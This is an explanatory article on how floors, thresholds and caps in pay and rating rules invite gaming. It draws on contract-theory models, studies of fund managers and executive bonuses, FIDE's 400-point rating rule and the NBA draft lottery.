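# How Floors and Thresholds in Scoring Rules Are Gamed

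## What are floors and thresholds, and what counts as gaming them?

A scoring rule turns a measured result into a score, a payment or a decision. Sales commissions, exam grades, tax schedules and credit checks all use such rules, as does the training of many AI systems. These rules often include a floor, which is a guaranteed minimum score or payment, or a threshold, which is a result at which the reward jumps. Some chess federations put a floor under a player's rating, and English hospitals have had to meet waiting-time thresholds. Designers have sensible reasons for using both, but both also let people collect a reward without doing what the designer intended, which is usually called gaming.

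Much of the vocabulary comes from contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how one party gets another to act on its behalf. The principal, such as an employer or a ministry, sets the rule that scores the results of the agent, such as a salesperson or a hospital. The principal cares about some goal but can rarely observe it in full, so it judges the agent by a metric, a number that stands for the goal. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) traces the difficulty to the combination of conflicting interests and the principal's inability to see everything the agent does. An insurer who could watch every careless act would refuse to pay for the resulting losses, and an insurer whose customers were all equally careful would not need to watch.

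Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), sets out the standard model. The agent chooses effort e, which the principal cannot see. The measured result is y = e + ε, where the random term ε represents luck. The principal has promised in advance to pay s(y). The agent weighs that payment against the effort required, so what the agent does depends largely on the shape of s.

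### The shape of the reward

The simplest scoring rule is a straight line, s(y) = y. A floor at F changes it to s(y) = max(F, y), so the agent receives the result or the guaranteed minimum, whichever is larger. Under a threshold at T, the agent receives one amount for results below T and a larger amount for results at or above it. The table compares the three rules, with a floor of 50 and a threshold of 80.

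| Result y | Straight line | Floor at 50 | Threshold at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| 79 | 79 | 79 | 50 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With the floor, an agent heading for 40 loses nothing by slipping to 0. With the threshold, an agent at 79 gains 50 from one more unit, and an agent at 80 gains nothing from twenty more. Both rules have flat stretches, where a change in the result doesn't change the score. A threshold has one on either side of a jump, where a tiny change in the result raises the score a great deal. A pure floor has no jump, only a kink at F, above which results affect the score again.

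A cap is the opposite of a floor. Under the rule s(y) = min(C, y), every result above C scores C, just as a floor gives every result below F the score F. Soviet factory directors faced something close to a cap, because planners based next year's target on this year's output. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) quote the resulting advice that a wise director beats the plan by 5 per cent and never by 25.

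Real contracts often combine all of these. *Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003) describes a typical executive bonus plan, in which pay is flat until performance reaches about 80% of the target. The manager receives a bonus for reaching that level, and the bonus then grows with performance up to a cap, commonly at 120%. *Recognition Rules and Accounting-Based Compensation* (Bonham, 2019) notes that firms still write such contracts despite decades of research pointing to their drawbacks. A floor can also exist without a contract clause. An employer can dismiss a salesperson but usually cannot bill her for a bad year, and economists call this limit on an agent's losses limited liability.

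### Five responses

Thresholds do lead to real improvement, as the principal hopes. For example, a salesperson who is at 70 with a week left in the month makes more calls and finds ten customers who would not otherwise have bought.

She could also take more risk. If she is heading for 40 under the floor rule, she might drop her steady accounts and spend the month on one large client who may well sign nothing. The floor limits her loss if the deal fails, and she keeps the gain if it succeeds.

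A salesperson can also change when sales are recorded without changing their total. Holmström describes one on a monthly bonus who is far from the target near the end of the month and holds sales back to get a head start on the next. A salesperson who has already made the target has the same reason to wait, while someone just short of it has a reason to pull sales forward. In one of Jensen's cases, managers at a heavy equipment maker shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands to book the revenue in the right quarter, then finished assembling them, at great cost, in a warehouse near the customer. He also watched managers at a durable goods manufacturer change course within one autumn. In September they announced a 10% price rise for 2 January, which gave customers a reason to order early. By November the bonus was plainly out of reach, and they announced the largest quarterly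 loss in the company's history. Jensen infers from the timing that the loss was a "big bath", in which managers who have already lost their bonus bring future expenses into the current year so that they can start the next one clean. The incentive to do this is real, since a worse year would not reduce their bonus any further.

Shifting results between periods can raise a manager's bonus even where the rule has no jump. Jensen gives the example of a bonus that rises faster and faster with performance. A manager who hits the budget every year earns an annual bonus of $12,000. If the manager instead arranges to reach 80% of budget one year and 120% the next, the bonuses are $10,000 and $20,000, an average of $15,000 for the same total performance.

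A fourth response, available to agents who handle many cases, such as pupils, patients or claims, is to move effort between cases. A teacher whose school counts the pupils above a pass mark gains most from helping those just under it, and least from helping those who will pass anyway or have no chance. Something similar happens across organisations. Bevan and Hood point out that a target puts pressure on organisations below it and gives those above it a reason to let their performance fall towards it.

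The last response is misreporting. In one of Jensen's examples, managers shipped baskets of fruit that weighed the same as the product and booked them as sales. At the Korean unit of Lernout & Hauspie, a Belgian speech-software company, managers with bonuses tied to sales targets faked 70% of nearly $160 million in sales. In one quarter, they booked 90% of the unit's revenue from 30 deals signed in the final nine days, 21 of which the company later had to cancel.

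### Where gaming begins

Gaming means raising the score, or collecting its reward, without a matching gain in the goal. Real improvement is therefore not gaming. Misreporting nearly always is, and taking risks, shifting results in time and redirecting effort can be, depending on what the principal wants.

An ice hockey team that trails by a goal in the last minute replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. The team is exploiting a floor in the scoring, since losing by two is no worse than losing by one, but nobody has cause to complain because the point of the match is to win. A fund manager who gambles clients' savings because his own bonus cannot go below zero is exploiting the same kind of floor, and his clients do have cause to complain. Whether changing the timing of results counts as gaming depends on how much harm it does. Jensen thinks that moving profit from one year to another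 probably does a firm little harm, but trucking half-built machines across Europe does more. A principal may also have set a threshold exactly where extra effort does the most good, and then people who shift effort towards it are doing what the principal intended.

Bevan and Hood define gaming broadly, as "reactive subversion", and include letting performance fall wherever no target applies. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) defines it more narrowly, as the gap between the rate an agent reports and the true rate. In its model, agents differ in a parameter λ that scales how much they lose by manipulating the rate, and those with the lowest λ are the most willing to game. A sale honestly recorded on a convenient date would not count as gaming in this model.

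The two definitions classify a case in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) differently. The government wanted every patient to be able to see a family doctor within two working days. Many practices met the target by refusing to book appointments any further ahead, and 30% of patients in one survey said they could not make an appointment three or more days in advance. The practices didn't have to falsify any records, but patients who wanted to book further ahead were worse off, and for Bevan and Hood that is enough to make it gaming. A practice manager could reply that the practice did exactly what the target required.

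Gaming is harder to judge when the agent deserves the reward anyway. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models a firm that accepts applicants above a threshold, where applicants can either improve or merely manipulate their features. A firm that anticipates manipulation sets a higher threshold than a naive firm would. The higher threshold gives unqualified applicants less reason to manipulate and qualified applicants more, and both changes benefit the firm. For example, a creditworthy borrower might pad her application to meet a threshold that the lender raised because other applicants pad theirs. Padding raises her score without making her more creditworthy, so she is gaming by the definition, even though the lender still gets a good loan.

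### Two laws about metrics

Discussions of gaming usually start from one of two maxims. One is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who stated it in a 1975 paper on monetary policy: a pattern that has held steadily in the data "will tend to collapse" when the authorities start using it for control. In 1970 Goodhart and Andrew Crockett had examined whether the quantity of money predicted changes in output and prices. The relationship at first looked quite stable, as *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) recounts, but the attempt to use it to manage the economy went badly. The original law is thus narrower than its reputation suggests. *What Is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) stresses that such regularities are real but depend on the institutions of the period that produced the data, so they may disappear if those institutions start to work differently.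 Goodhart has since called the law "a throwaway line in a speech", according to Radix UK's *Big data*.

The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed Campbell's law in the 1970s, while writing about how to evaluate social programmes. It holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the process it was meant to monitor. Most people who cite Goodhart's law today mean something much closer to this. According to Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, Campbell saw participants exploiting a metric, while Goodhart saw an inference break down because the rules had changed. Manheim thinks Campbell probably had the idea first. The popular version of Goodhart's law, that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure, is a later paraphrase by Keith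 Hoskin. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, treat the name as a loose label for several distinct failures.

### A bad metric and a badly shaped reward

Manheim lists four causes of failure in metrics: data that are easy to collect but irrelevant, an imperfect correlation between metric and goal, incentives attached to something that does not cause the goal, and confusion about what the goal is. His example of a misplaced incentive is a teacher who notices that pupils who ask questions learn more and starts giving marks for questions. The pupils then ask more questions but do not learn more. All four causes concern the relation between the metric and the goal, not the function s(y) that turns the metric into a reward.

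Floors and thresholds encourage gaming even when the metric measures the goal perfectly. Suppose the principal cares only about total sales, the firm counts them accurately, and a salesperson sells 70 in each of two months. Under the threshold rule in the table, she receives 50 each month, or 100 in all. If she moves ten of the second month's orders into the first, she sells 80 and 60 and receives 150. Under the floor rule, she receives 140 for selling 70 each month, but if she can move every order into one month, she receives 190, because she still gets the guaranteed 50 for the month with no sales. Total sales are 140 in every case, so she is paid more for the same result.

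Under the linear scheme, she receives 140 however she spreads her sales across the months. Holmström calls linear schemes "robust to gaming" because the next sale pays the same whenever she makes it. Jensen draws the same lesson about company budgets, and would let firms keep their targets for planning but remove them from the pay formula.

Making pay linear does not fix a bad metric, however. Holmström shows this with an agent who has two activities, useful work e₁ and manipulation e₂. The principal values only e₁, but the metric is the sum e₁ + e₂. Even when pay is linear and luck plays no part, the agent does some of each, and manipulates more as the pay per unit rises. The remedy in that model is to weaken the incentive, whatever its shape.

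Many scandals involve both faults. At the American bank Wells Fargo, managers under tightening sales goals opened accounts for customers without their knowledge. The goals set a threshold, and the number of accounts was a poor measure of valuable business. By the estimate Holmström cites, the phantom accounts earned the bank only $2.6 million, compared with $185 million in penalties.

Misreporting doesn't fit neatly into the distinction, because a metric that an agent can falsify is already imperfect. Jensen concedes that agents have some reason to lie even when the pay line is straight, since a bigger number still brings a bigger bonus, and that only good controls and penalties address this. But the shape of the rule affects how much an agent at a given sales level gains from lying. With the threshold in the table, one invented sale is worth 50 to an agent at 79 and nothing to an agent at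 60, while on the straight line it is worth 1 to every agent.

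## Why does a guaranteed minimum reward risk-taking?

An agent whose pay cannot fall below a floor keeps the gains from a risky choice and leaves part of the losses to somebody else. Suppose she earns one unit for every unit of output above 100, and nothing for output of 100 or less. If she is sure to produce exactly 100, she earns nothing. If she instead takes an even chance of producing 60 or 140, she earns either 0 or 40, which averages 20. Average output is still 100, so the principal pays 20 more on average for the same output.

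She will even accept gambles that lower her average output. With a 45% chance of producing 140 and a 55% chance of producing 60, her average output falls to 96, but she still earns 18 on average. The table adds two gambles that are more extreme.

| Choice | Average output | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 for certain | 100 | 0 |
| Even chance of 60 or 140 | 100 | 20 |
| 55% chance of 60, 45% chance of 140 | 96 | 18 |
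| Even chance of 0 or 200 | 100 | 50 |
| 99% chance of 0, 1% chance of 200 | 2 | 1 |

An agent who cares only about her average pay prefers the last of these to a sure 100, although it cuts expected output by 98%.

A gamble that leaves her average output unchanged can raise her average pay only if it could take her output below 100. If she is on course for 150, she earns 50. An even chance of 120 or 180 also earns her 50 on average, because pay rises in a straight line over that range. A three-in-four chance of 200 and a one-in-four chance of 0 also averages 150, but it earns her 75 on average, because the floor absorbs most of the loss when her output is 0.

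### The most an agent can gain by gambling

How much can she gain if she may choose any gamble that leaves average output unchanged? The answer is the concave closure of the pay rule. A curve is concave if it never gets steeper as output rises, and convex if it never gets flatter. To find the concave closure, draw pay against output and stretch a string tightly over the top of the graph. The string touches the graph in some places and bridges the dips in between. In symbols, for a pay rule s and an expected output x,

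s^c(x) = sup { (1 − p)·s(w) + p·s(z) : (1 − p)·w + p·z = x }

Here w is the bad result, z is the good result, and p is the chance of the good result. The condition after the colon requires the gamble's average result to be x, and "sup" means the highest average reward such a gamble can reach.

In the example, the string runs straight from a pay of 0 at output 0 to a pay of 100 at output 200, so s^c(x) = x/2. At an output of 100, s^c is 50, which is the average pay from the even chance of an output of 0 or 200. No other gamble can beat that, because pay is never more than half of output for outputs up to 200, so average pay cannot be more than half of average output.

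An agent gains by gambling wherever the pay rule lies below its concave closure, which is the lowest concave curve that never falls below the rule. A floor followed by a rising stretch always creates such a gap around the point where pay starts to rise.

### The no-gaming constraint

*Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018; published in *Theoretical Economics* in 2020) examines what contract a principal should offer when the agent can gamble in this way. In the model, the principal first announces a pay rule s under which the agent can never owe more than a fixed amount. If the agent accepts, she chooses how much effort to make, at a private cost that rises at an increasing rate. Her effort, together with luck, produces an intermediate output x, which only she sees. She can then add any noise she likes to x at no cost, as long as the average stays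 at x, and the result is the final output y. The principal observes only y and pays her s(y).

Intermediate output stands for what people inside an organisation know before the final results. A chief executive often knows before the end of a quarter whether she will meet her earnings target. If she is going to miss it, she can cut maintenance or research, which lifts reported earnings but leaves a small chance of something going badly wrong later.

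Suppose the principal offers max(0, y − 100), hoping to pay only for good results. Whatever x is, a risk-neutral agent (one who cares only about average pay) gambles it for a final output of 0 or 200, and her pay averages x/2. If the principal had instead promised her half of the output, her pay would also average x/2 for every x, so she would work just as hard and have no reason to gamble.

Whenever a pay rule provokes gambling, the principal can offer the rule's concave closure instead and be no worse off, or strictly better off if either side dislikes risk. The principal therefore need only consider rules that make the agent's utility (the value she puts on her pay) concave in output. Barron and colleagues call this requirement the no-gaming constraint.

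### Why the best contract is a straight line

Without the no-gaming constraint, the principal would want a very convex contract. It cannot charge the agent for failure, and the highest outputs are the best evidence that she worked hard, so the cheapest way to motivate her is to pay nothing until output is close to the top. This is why some models of limited liability favour a bonus threshold. The constraint rules out such contracts, leaving those in which pay rises in a straight line or flattens as output rises.

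If the agent is risk-neutral, a linear contract is optimal. Suppose a line replaces any pay curve that flattens as output rises, starting from the same pay at the worst possible output and leaving the agent equally well off overall. The line pays less at low and middling outputs and more at high ones. Because high outputs are likelier when she works hard, she now works at least as hard as before. The principal also carries less risk, since it pays out more in good times and less in bad. If the principal is even slightly risk-averse, the linear contract is the only optimal one. Barron and colleagues thus arrive at the linear pay that Holmström recommends, and their reason is that the agent is free to gamble.

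Limited liability still applies under the linear contract, but pay reaches its minimum only at the worst possible output. This can make the contract expensive. In the example, pay starts from 0 at an output of 0 and rises by half a unit for each unit of output. If the agent could also lose 200, pay would have to start from 0 at an output of −200. With the same slope, an agent who produced 100 would earn 150, more than she had made for the principal. The principal would have to settle for a flatter line and less effort. In the model, the effort worth paying for shrinks towards zero as the worst possible loss grows without limit. This is a problem for jobs such as trading, where one person can lose far more than she is ever likely to earn for the firm.

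### Risk aversion and costly gambles

The linear result depends on the agent being indifferent to risk. If she is risk-averse, the constraint applies to her utility, so her pay can curve upwards to some extent. Suppose she values pay at its square root, and the principal pays y²/400 for an output of y. She then receives 25 for an output of 100 and 100 for an output of 200. Swapping a certain output of 100 for an even chance of 0 or 200 would double her average pay from 25 to 50, but her average utility would stay at 5, so she gains nothing by gambling. When limited liability binds, the best contract makes her utility linear in output over the low range. Her utility may flatten at higher outputs, because each further unit of it costs the principal more money than the last.

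Gambling can also carry a cost, such as the work of arranging it or the risk of discovery. Barron and colleagues assume that this cost grows with the spread of the gamble and find that the best contract for a risk-neutral agent is then convex, with the extra pay from a gamble exactly matching its cost. If a gamble costs k times its variance, the principal can add ky² to a linear contract, where y is output. Swapping a certain 100 for an even chance of 60 or 140 then raises average pay by 1,600k, which is also what the gamble costs the agent. As the cost falls to zero, the contract approaches a linear one.

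Whether linear pay is optimal also depends on the type of gamble. An entrepreneur may have to choose between a safe project and a risky one before she knows how either is going. Linear pay is still optimal if that choice amounts to randomising her own effort, but it may not be if she can instead add independent noise to the result at the outset.

### Borrowers and banks

In 1976, before this model, Jensen and William Meckling described much the same problem between a company's owners and its lenders. The owners have limited liability, so if the company owes 100 and is worth V, they receive max(0, V − 100), the same pay rule as in the example. The lenders receive the rest. If the company is worth exactly 100, the lenders get all of it. If it has an even chance of being worth 60 or 140, the owners receive 20 on average and the lenders 80. In the version that averages 96, the owners gain 18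 on average and the lenders lose 22.

A bank close to insolvency is in the same position, and economists call a risky bet made at that point "gambling for resurrection". American savings and loan associations in the early 1980s are the standard example. They had made long-term, fixed-rate mortgages, and when interest rates rose, many of them owed more than their loans were worth. Regulators let hundreds of them stay open. Because deposits were insured, savers had little reason to withdraw their money, and many of the associations put it into risky commercial property.

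Troubled banks are widely believed to behave like this. *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019) quotes a 2004 paper that describes such behavior as typical of banks in distress. But a later version, *How Important is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?* (2020), found that distressed banks reduced their borrowing relative to their capital and became less risky on observable measures. It covered 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, two periods that each included a financial crisis.

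The floor under shareholders' losses may encourage risk-taking, but other forces seem to have outweighed it on average. Regulators put pressure on weak banks, managers have their own reasons for caution, and a bank that survives keeps a valuable licence. A minority of banks could still have gambled heavily.

### Fund managers in the second half of the year

Mutual funds allow a more direct test, because many managers on similar pay compete over the same calendar year. Keith Brown and Laura Starks describe a typical bonus in *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, published in strategy+business. A manager who finishes in the top quarter of her peer group receives a bonus equal to her salary, one in the next quarter receives half that, and one below the median receives none. A manager who is behind in July will earn her basic salary whether she finishes just below the median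 or last, though a terrible result might get her fired. The fund company's income works similarly. The company charges a percentage of the money it manages, and new money goes mainly to winning funds, while losing funds tend to keep the money they have.

In *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) looked for the resulting gambles in 334 growth-oriented funds between 1976 and 1991. They treated each year as a tournament and compared the volatility of each fund's returns before and after mid-year. Funds that were behind at mid-year tended to raise their volatility more than funds that were ahead. They found that this pattern was much stronger towards the end of the period, when the financial press was paying more attention to rankings.

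A few monthly returns give only a rough estimate of a fund's risk over half a year. *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Busse, 2001) used daily returns instead, and the pattern disappeared. Busse traced the difference to correlation between returns on successive days, which biases volatility estimates based on monthly returns.

His criticism is weaker against *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives* (Chevalier and Ellison, 1995), which examined the shares that funds actually held. Using data on funds from 1982 to 1992, Chevalier and Ellison estimated how much new money each level of performance attracted. From this they worked out which funds stood to gain from more risk late in the year, and which from less. They compared portfolios in September and December of the same year and found that funds had changed their risk in the direction predicted from their incentives.

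The strength of the incentive has also varied over time. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* finds that before 2000, poorly performing funds took more risk towards the end of the year, but after 2000 they did not. Managers shifted risk less when the relationship between performance and new money became less convex, as the theory predicts.

Investors appear to earn less because of these gambles. In *Risk Shifting and Mutual Fund Performance*, Huang, Sialm and Zhang used funds' holdings to measure changes in risk and found that funds that increased their risk did worse than those that kept it steady. The funds with the most to gain from taking risk did particularly badly after increasing it. These findings seem to fit the gamble that averages 96 better than the one that averages 100.

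### Gambling with the calendar

An agent can also exploit a floor without taking risks, by moving results between periods. Barron and colleagues prove that this timing problem is equivalent to the risk-taking problem. In the timing version of their model, the agent's effort determines total output for the year, and the agent chooses when that output appears. The principal applies the same pay rule at every moment, so the share of the year the agent spends at each level of output plays the same role as the probability of that output in a gamble.

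Under the original pay rule, with output and pay measured as yearly rates, an agent who produces at a rate of 100 all year earns nothing. If she produces at 200 for half the year and nothing for the other half, her total output is the same but she earns 50. That is the value of the concave closure at 100, and this time she gets it with certainty. Salespeople with quotas do something similar when they bunch their orders.

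The result depends on applying the same rule separately to each period. A principal that paid only on the year's total would remove the incentive within that year but not from one year to the next, and most executive bonuses reset every year.

### Making a bad year worse

The equivalence makes precise the "big bath" that Jensen describes among managers who have already missed their bonus. *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions* (Healy 1984, published as a journal article in 1985) was an early attempt to test for it using the terms of actual bonus plans. The plans typically set aside a share p of any earnings E above a lower bound L, so the bonus pool was p × max(0, E − L). Standard Oil of California, for example, allowed a bonus pool of 2% of the amount by which its 1980 income exceeded 6% of its capital.

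Managers can influence E through accruals, the accounting entries that separate reported earnings from cash flow, for example by choosing a depreciation method or delaying a delivery. Such choices mostly shift earnings from one year to another, so raising earnings now lowers them later.

Suppose the bonus pool is 2% of earnings above $100 million, and the manager can move up to $10 million between this year and the next. If this year's earnings are heading for $80 million, she cannot reach the $100 million bound, so she does best to report $70 million and carry the other $10 million forward. If next year would have brought in $120 million, it now brings in $130 million, and the pool grows from $400,000 to $600,000. At $95 million, she can choose to reach $105 million and collect a small bonus now, at the expense of a larger one later. Once earnings are well above the bound, she has reason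 to bring income forward. If the plan also has a cap, she has reason to push income into the future again once earnings pass the cap.

Healy collected the plans of 94 large American industrial companies, covering 1,527 company-years between 1930 and 1980. Among plans with no cap, accruals averaged −3.7% of assets in the 74 company-years with earnings below the bound, against −1.6% in the 1,006 above it. Managers who had missed the bonus therefore seemed to report lower earnings than they had to. But accruals were negative in 62% of the company-years below the bound and 64% of those above it, whereas his theory predicts that they would be negative more often below. The results were stronger for plans that also had a cap. In a separate test, changes in accounting methods did not follow the predicted pattern at all.

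Healy himself pointed out a weakness in the test. He classed a year as below the bound if reported earnings were below it, but reported earnings already include accruals. Some accruals are negative for reasons unrelated to a manager's choices, and they lower earnings. Years with large negative accruals would therefore tend to fall below the bound even if managers ignored their bonuses.

Holthausen, Larcker and Sloan (1995), in *Annual Bonus Schemes and the Manipulation of Earnings*, used confidential data on individual executives' bonus plans. Like Healy, they found signs that managers held earnings down once their bonuses had reached the maximum. They found no such evidence below the minimum, and concluded that Healy's result there probably came from his method.

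Gaver, Gaver and Austin (1995), in *Additional evidence on bonus plans and income management*, reported the opposite of a big bath. According to *Reexamining and Refining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management* (Ma and Olson, 2026), managers below the bound in that study used accruals to raise earnings, as they would if they wanted to smooth profits from year to year. A 1999 study by Guidry, Leone and Rock, which compared business units within one large conglomerate, gave more support to Healy's prediction. But unit managers have less influence over strategy than chief executives, so the result may not apply to chief executives.

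Accruals are hard to interpret partly because they reflect the state of the business as well as the manager's choices. A slump can push a whole industry below its bonus targets and change every company's accruals at the same time. Ma and Olson try to avoid this problem by looking at tax. An American company has to give its best estimate of its full-year tax rate in its third-quarter accounts. Applying that rate to the year's actual pre-tax income gives the after-tax earnings the company would have reported if it hadn't changed the estimate. Reported earnings are lower than this if the year-end rate is above the estimate, and higher if it is below.

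Ma and Olson studied 948 company-years from 2010 to 2017 in which the chief executive's bonus depended on after-tax earnings. Companies whose earnings finished below the minimum for a bonus tended to raise their tax rate in the fourth quarter, and they raised it more the further they were from the minimum. Within this group, a one-standard-deviation increase in the distance went with a rise of about 2.6% in the fourth-quarter rate and a fall of about 0.15% in the annual return on assets. Companies that could still earn a bonus lowered their tax rate, mainly where the plan paid a lump sum for reaching the minimum. Ma and Olson found no sign that companies above the maximum held earnings down because of the bonus formula.

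Ma and Olson support Healy's theory at the lower bound, where Holthausen and colleagues rejected it, but don't find the effect at the upper bound that Holthausen and colleagues confirmed. The dispute over the lower bound is still open. The tax measure is more specific to the company than accruals are, but a company whose prospects have worsened may have to write off tax benefits it no longer expects to use, which raises its tax rate regardless of any bonus. Ma and Olson accept that large economic changes late in the year could affect the rate, but argue that these would add noise without bias. That is hard to assume, because such write-offs are more likely in bad years.

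They also follow the earlier studies in using final reported earnings to classify a company as below the minimum. An unexpected tax charge can therefore put a company in that group even if it would otherwise have earned its executive a bonus. Sorting companies by their earnings before any tax adjustment would avoid this, but it would also group executives who had given up on the bonus with those who could still reach it and had strong reason to raise earnings rather than lower them.

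## What happens when a guaranteed minimum can be collected repeatedly?

Executives usually collect a bonus once a year, but under other rules people collect a reward every time they win a game or open an account. A guaranteed minimum that looks harmless when collected once can add up when the same person collects it repeatedly.

### A minimum gain for every win

Chess ratings use the Elo system, which compares each result with the one that the two players' ratings predict. A win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a player rated D points above an opponent, the usual formula for the expected score is

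E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

After the game, the player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K is 10 for a grandmaster. Between equally rated players E is ½, so a win adds 5 points. A strong favourite gains much less by winning and loses more by failing to win. The International Chess Federation (FIDE, 2021) finds E from a conversion table instead of the formula. At a gap of 400 points, the table gives the favourite an expected score of 92%, compared with 91% from the formula.

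FIDE's "400-point rule" treated any rating gap above 400 points as exactly 400. The chess statistician Jeff Sonas, quoted in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025), explains that the favourite's expected score could therefore never exceed 92%, so a grandmaster gained at least 10 × (1 − 0.92) = 0.8 points for every win, even against a beginner. The minimum applied only to wins. A grandmaster who drew lost 4.2 points and needed more than five wins at the minimum gain to recover them.

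Normally, a player who does better than expected gains points, which raises their expected score, so the gains shrink until results match expectations. In very uneven games, the cap stopped the expected score from rising. A grandmaster who averaged 96.5% against weak opponents would gain about 0.45 points a game, or 45 points in a hundred games, and would keep gaining at that rate however high their rating went.

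In September 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, the world's second-ranked chess player, entered the Louisiana and Iowa state championships. According to *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025), he won all 11 of his rated games against opponents rated no higher than 2250, and gained nine points. This raised his rating to 2816, matching his career high.

Nakamura mainly needed games rather than rating points. FIDE reserved one place in the 2026 Candidates Tournament, which decides who challenges the world champion, for the player with the highest rating. To be eligible, he had to play 40 classical (slow) games by 31 December, as *Nakamura Wins Iowa Chess Open, 11 More Games For Candidates Requirement* explains. Magnus Carlsen, the only player ranked above him, seemed unlikely to compete, and Nakamura was already 18 points ahead of the next player. Playing 40 games against elite opponents would have put that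 lead at risk, but under the 400-point rule he could expect to increase it by playing club players. Carlsen called the plan shameless but "probably the right thing to do" (*FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'*, 2025).

From 1 October 2025, FIDE applied the full rating gap to players rated 2650 and above, about 70 people. Its chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, announced the end of "farming". He confirmed that Nakamura had triggered the change, but said FIDE had then found at least five more players at that level who regularly entered events full of very low-rated opponents.

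Nakamura kept playing anyway. In October he scored 5.5 out of 6 at a tournament in Canada and lost 3.4 rating points, according to *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025). If all six opponents were rated more than 400 points below him, he would have lost only 0.2 under the old rule. He then scored 4.5 out of 5 near Washington, lost points again, and reached the 40 games he needed. The amendment had removed the reward for each win but left the games requirement unchanged. In July 2026 FIDE dropped the rating-based place from qualification for the 2028 Candidates, according to Le360's *World chess body FIDE overhauls World Cup, Candidates qualification* (2026).

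### A new threshold at 2650

Sonas had already found that between January 2022 and April 2023, players rated 2600–2799 scored 192 points in 199 games against opponents rated below 2000. That is 96.5%, or roughly 12.5 out of 13. The 92% cap set the expected score too low, which is why farming raised ratings. But without the cap, FIDE's table gives an expected score of 100% for gaps above about 735 points, which is too high.

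Sonas suggested that a cap at 500 or 600 points might have worked better. The table applies each version to a grandmaster who scores 12.5 out of 13 against opponents rated at least 750 points lower.

| Rule | Expected score per game | Gain from a win | Loss from a draw | Change after 12.5 out of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap at 400 points | 92% | 0.8 | 4.2 | +5.4 |
| Cap at 500 points | 96% | 0.4 | 4.6 | +0.2 |
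| Cap at 600 points | 98% | 0.2 | 4.8 | −2.4 |
| No cap | 100% | 0 | 5.0 | −5.0 |

With a cap at 500 points, a player would still gain something from each win, but the occasional draw would cancel nearly all of those gains. Collecting a guaranteed minimum repeatedly therefore yields little if the designer sets it close to what the result is really worth. Sonas's sample of 199 games is too small to choose between 500 and 600, since the true average could easily be two percentage points higher or lower, but it shows that 92% was too low.

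The amendment also created a threshold at 2650. Sonas pointed out that two players on either side of it could now both score 12.5 out of 13, and the lower-rated player would gain about 5 points while the higher-rated one lost 5. He put the edge between 2650 and 2651, but under FIDE's wording it falls between 2649 and 2650. A player just above the line now has good reason to avoid open tournaments, which anyone may enter. Sutovsky defended 2650 by saying that players above it rarely meet weak opponents, while grandmasters below it mostly play in large opens. The English grandmaster David Howell replied that the change would hurt players who depend on opens for a living. He proposed instead a minimum average rating for opponents in Candidates qualification, which would have addressed Nakamura's case more directly.

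FIDE had tried limiting repetition before. *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points* (TarjeiJS) lists four wordings of the rule in under four years. From January 2022 to February 2024, a player could benefit from the cap in only one game per tournament. FIDE lifted that limit in March 2024 as part of an effort to stop ratings from drifting downwards.

Under a different rule for rapid and blitz, games since December 2024 are not supposed to be rated if the players are 600 or more points apart and one of them is above 2600 (FIDE, 2024). A software error kept the rule from taking effect for most of a year, and when FIDE corrected its lists, the blitz specialist Oleksandr Bortnyk lost points. Sutovsky said that most of Bortnyk's recent gains had come from hundreds of games against players nearly 1,000 points below him. Bortnyk answered that he had simply played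 in the few tournaments available to him. Both accounts could be true, since the cap gave him the same number of points whatever his reasons for playing.

### A guaranteed pick for losing

A repeated minimum can also soften failure. Every year the teams of the National Basketball Association (NBA) take turns choosing the best new players, and weaker teams get early picks to help them recover. A team that stays bad can collect this help each season. This also gives teams with no hope of reaching the playoffs a reason to lose deliberately, which is known as tanking.

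Until 2026 the NBA held a lottery among the 14 teams that missed the playoffs, but only for the first four picks. The remaining teams then chose in reverse order of their records (NBC Sports, *NBA owners overwhelmingly approve new '3-2-1' lottery reform/anti-tanking proposal*, 2026). The worst team could pick no lower than fifth, because at most four teams could jump ahead of it. The second-worst could pick no lower than sixth, and the third-worst no lower than seventh. All three had the same 14% chance of the first pick. Finishing last instead of third-last therefore did not improve a team's chances in the lottery, but it raised the team's guaranteed minimum from the seventh pick to the fifth.

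Trades between teams could make the guarantee more valuable. Washington had traded its 2026 pick to New York but would keep it if it fell in the top eight. FanSided's *Final NBA Draft Lottery odds* (2026) points out that Washington secured the pick by finishing with the worst record. Utah also needed its pick to fall in the top eight, and only the four worst teams were certain of that. For both teams, dropping from eighth to ninth would have meant losing the pick instead of choosing one place later.

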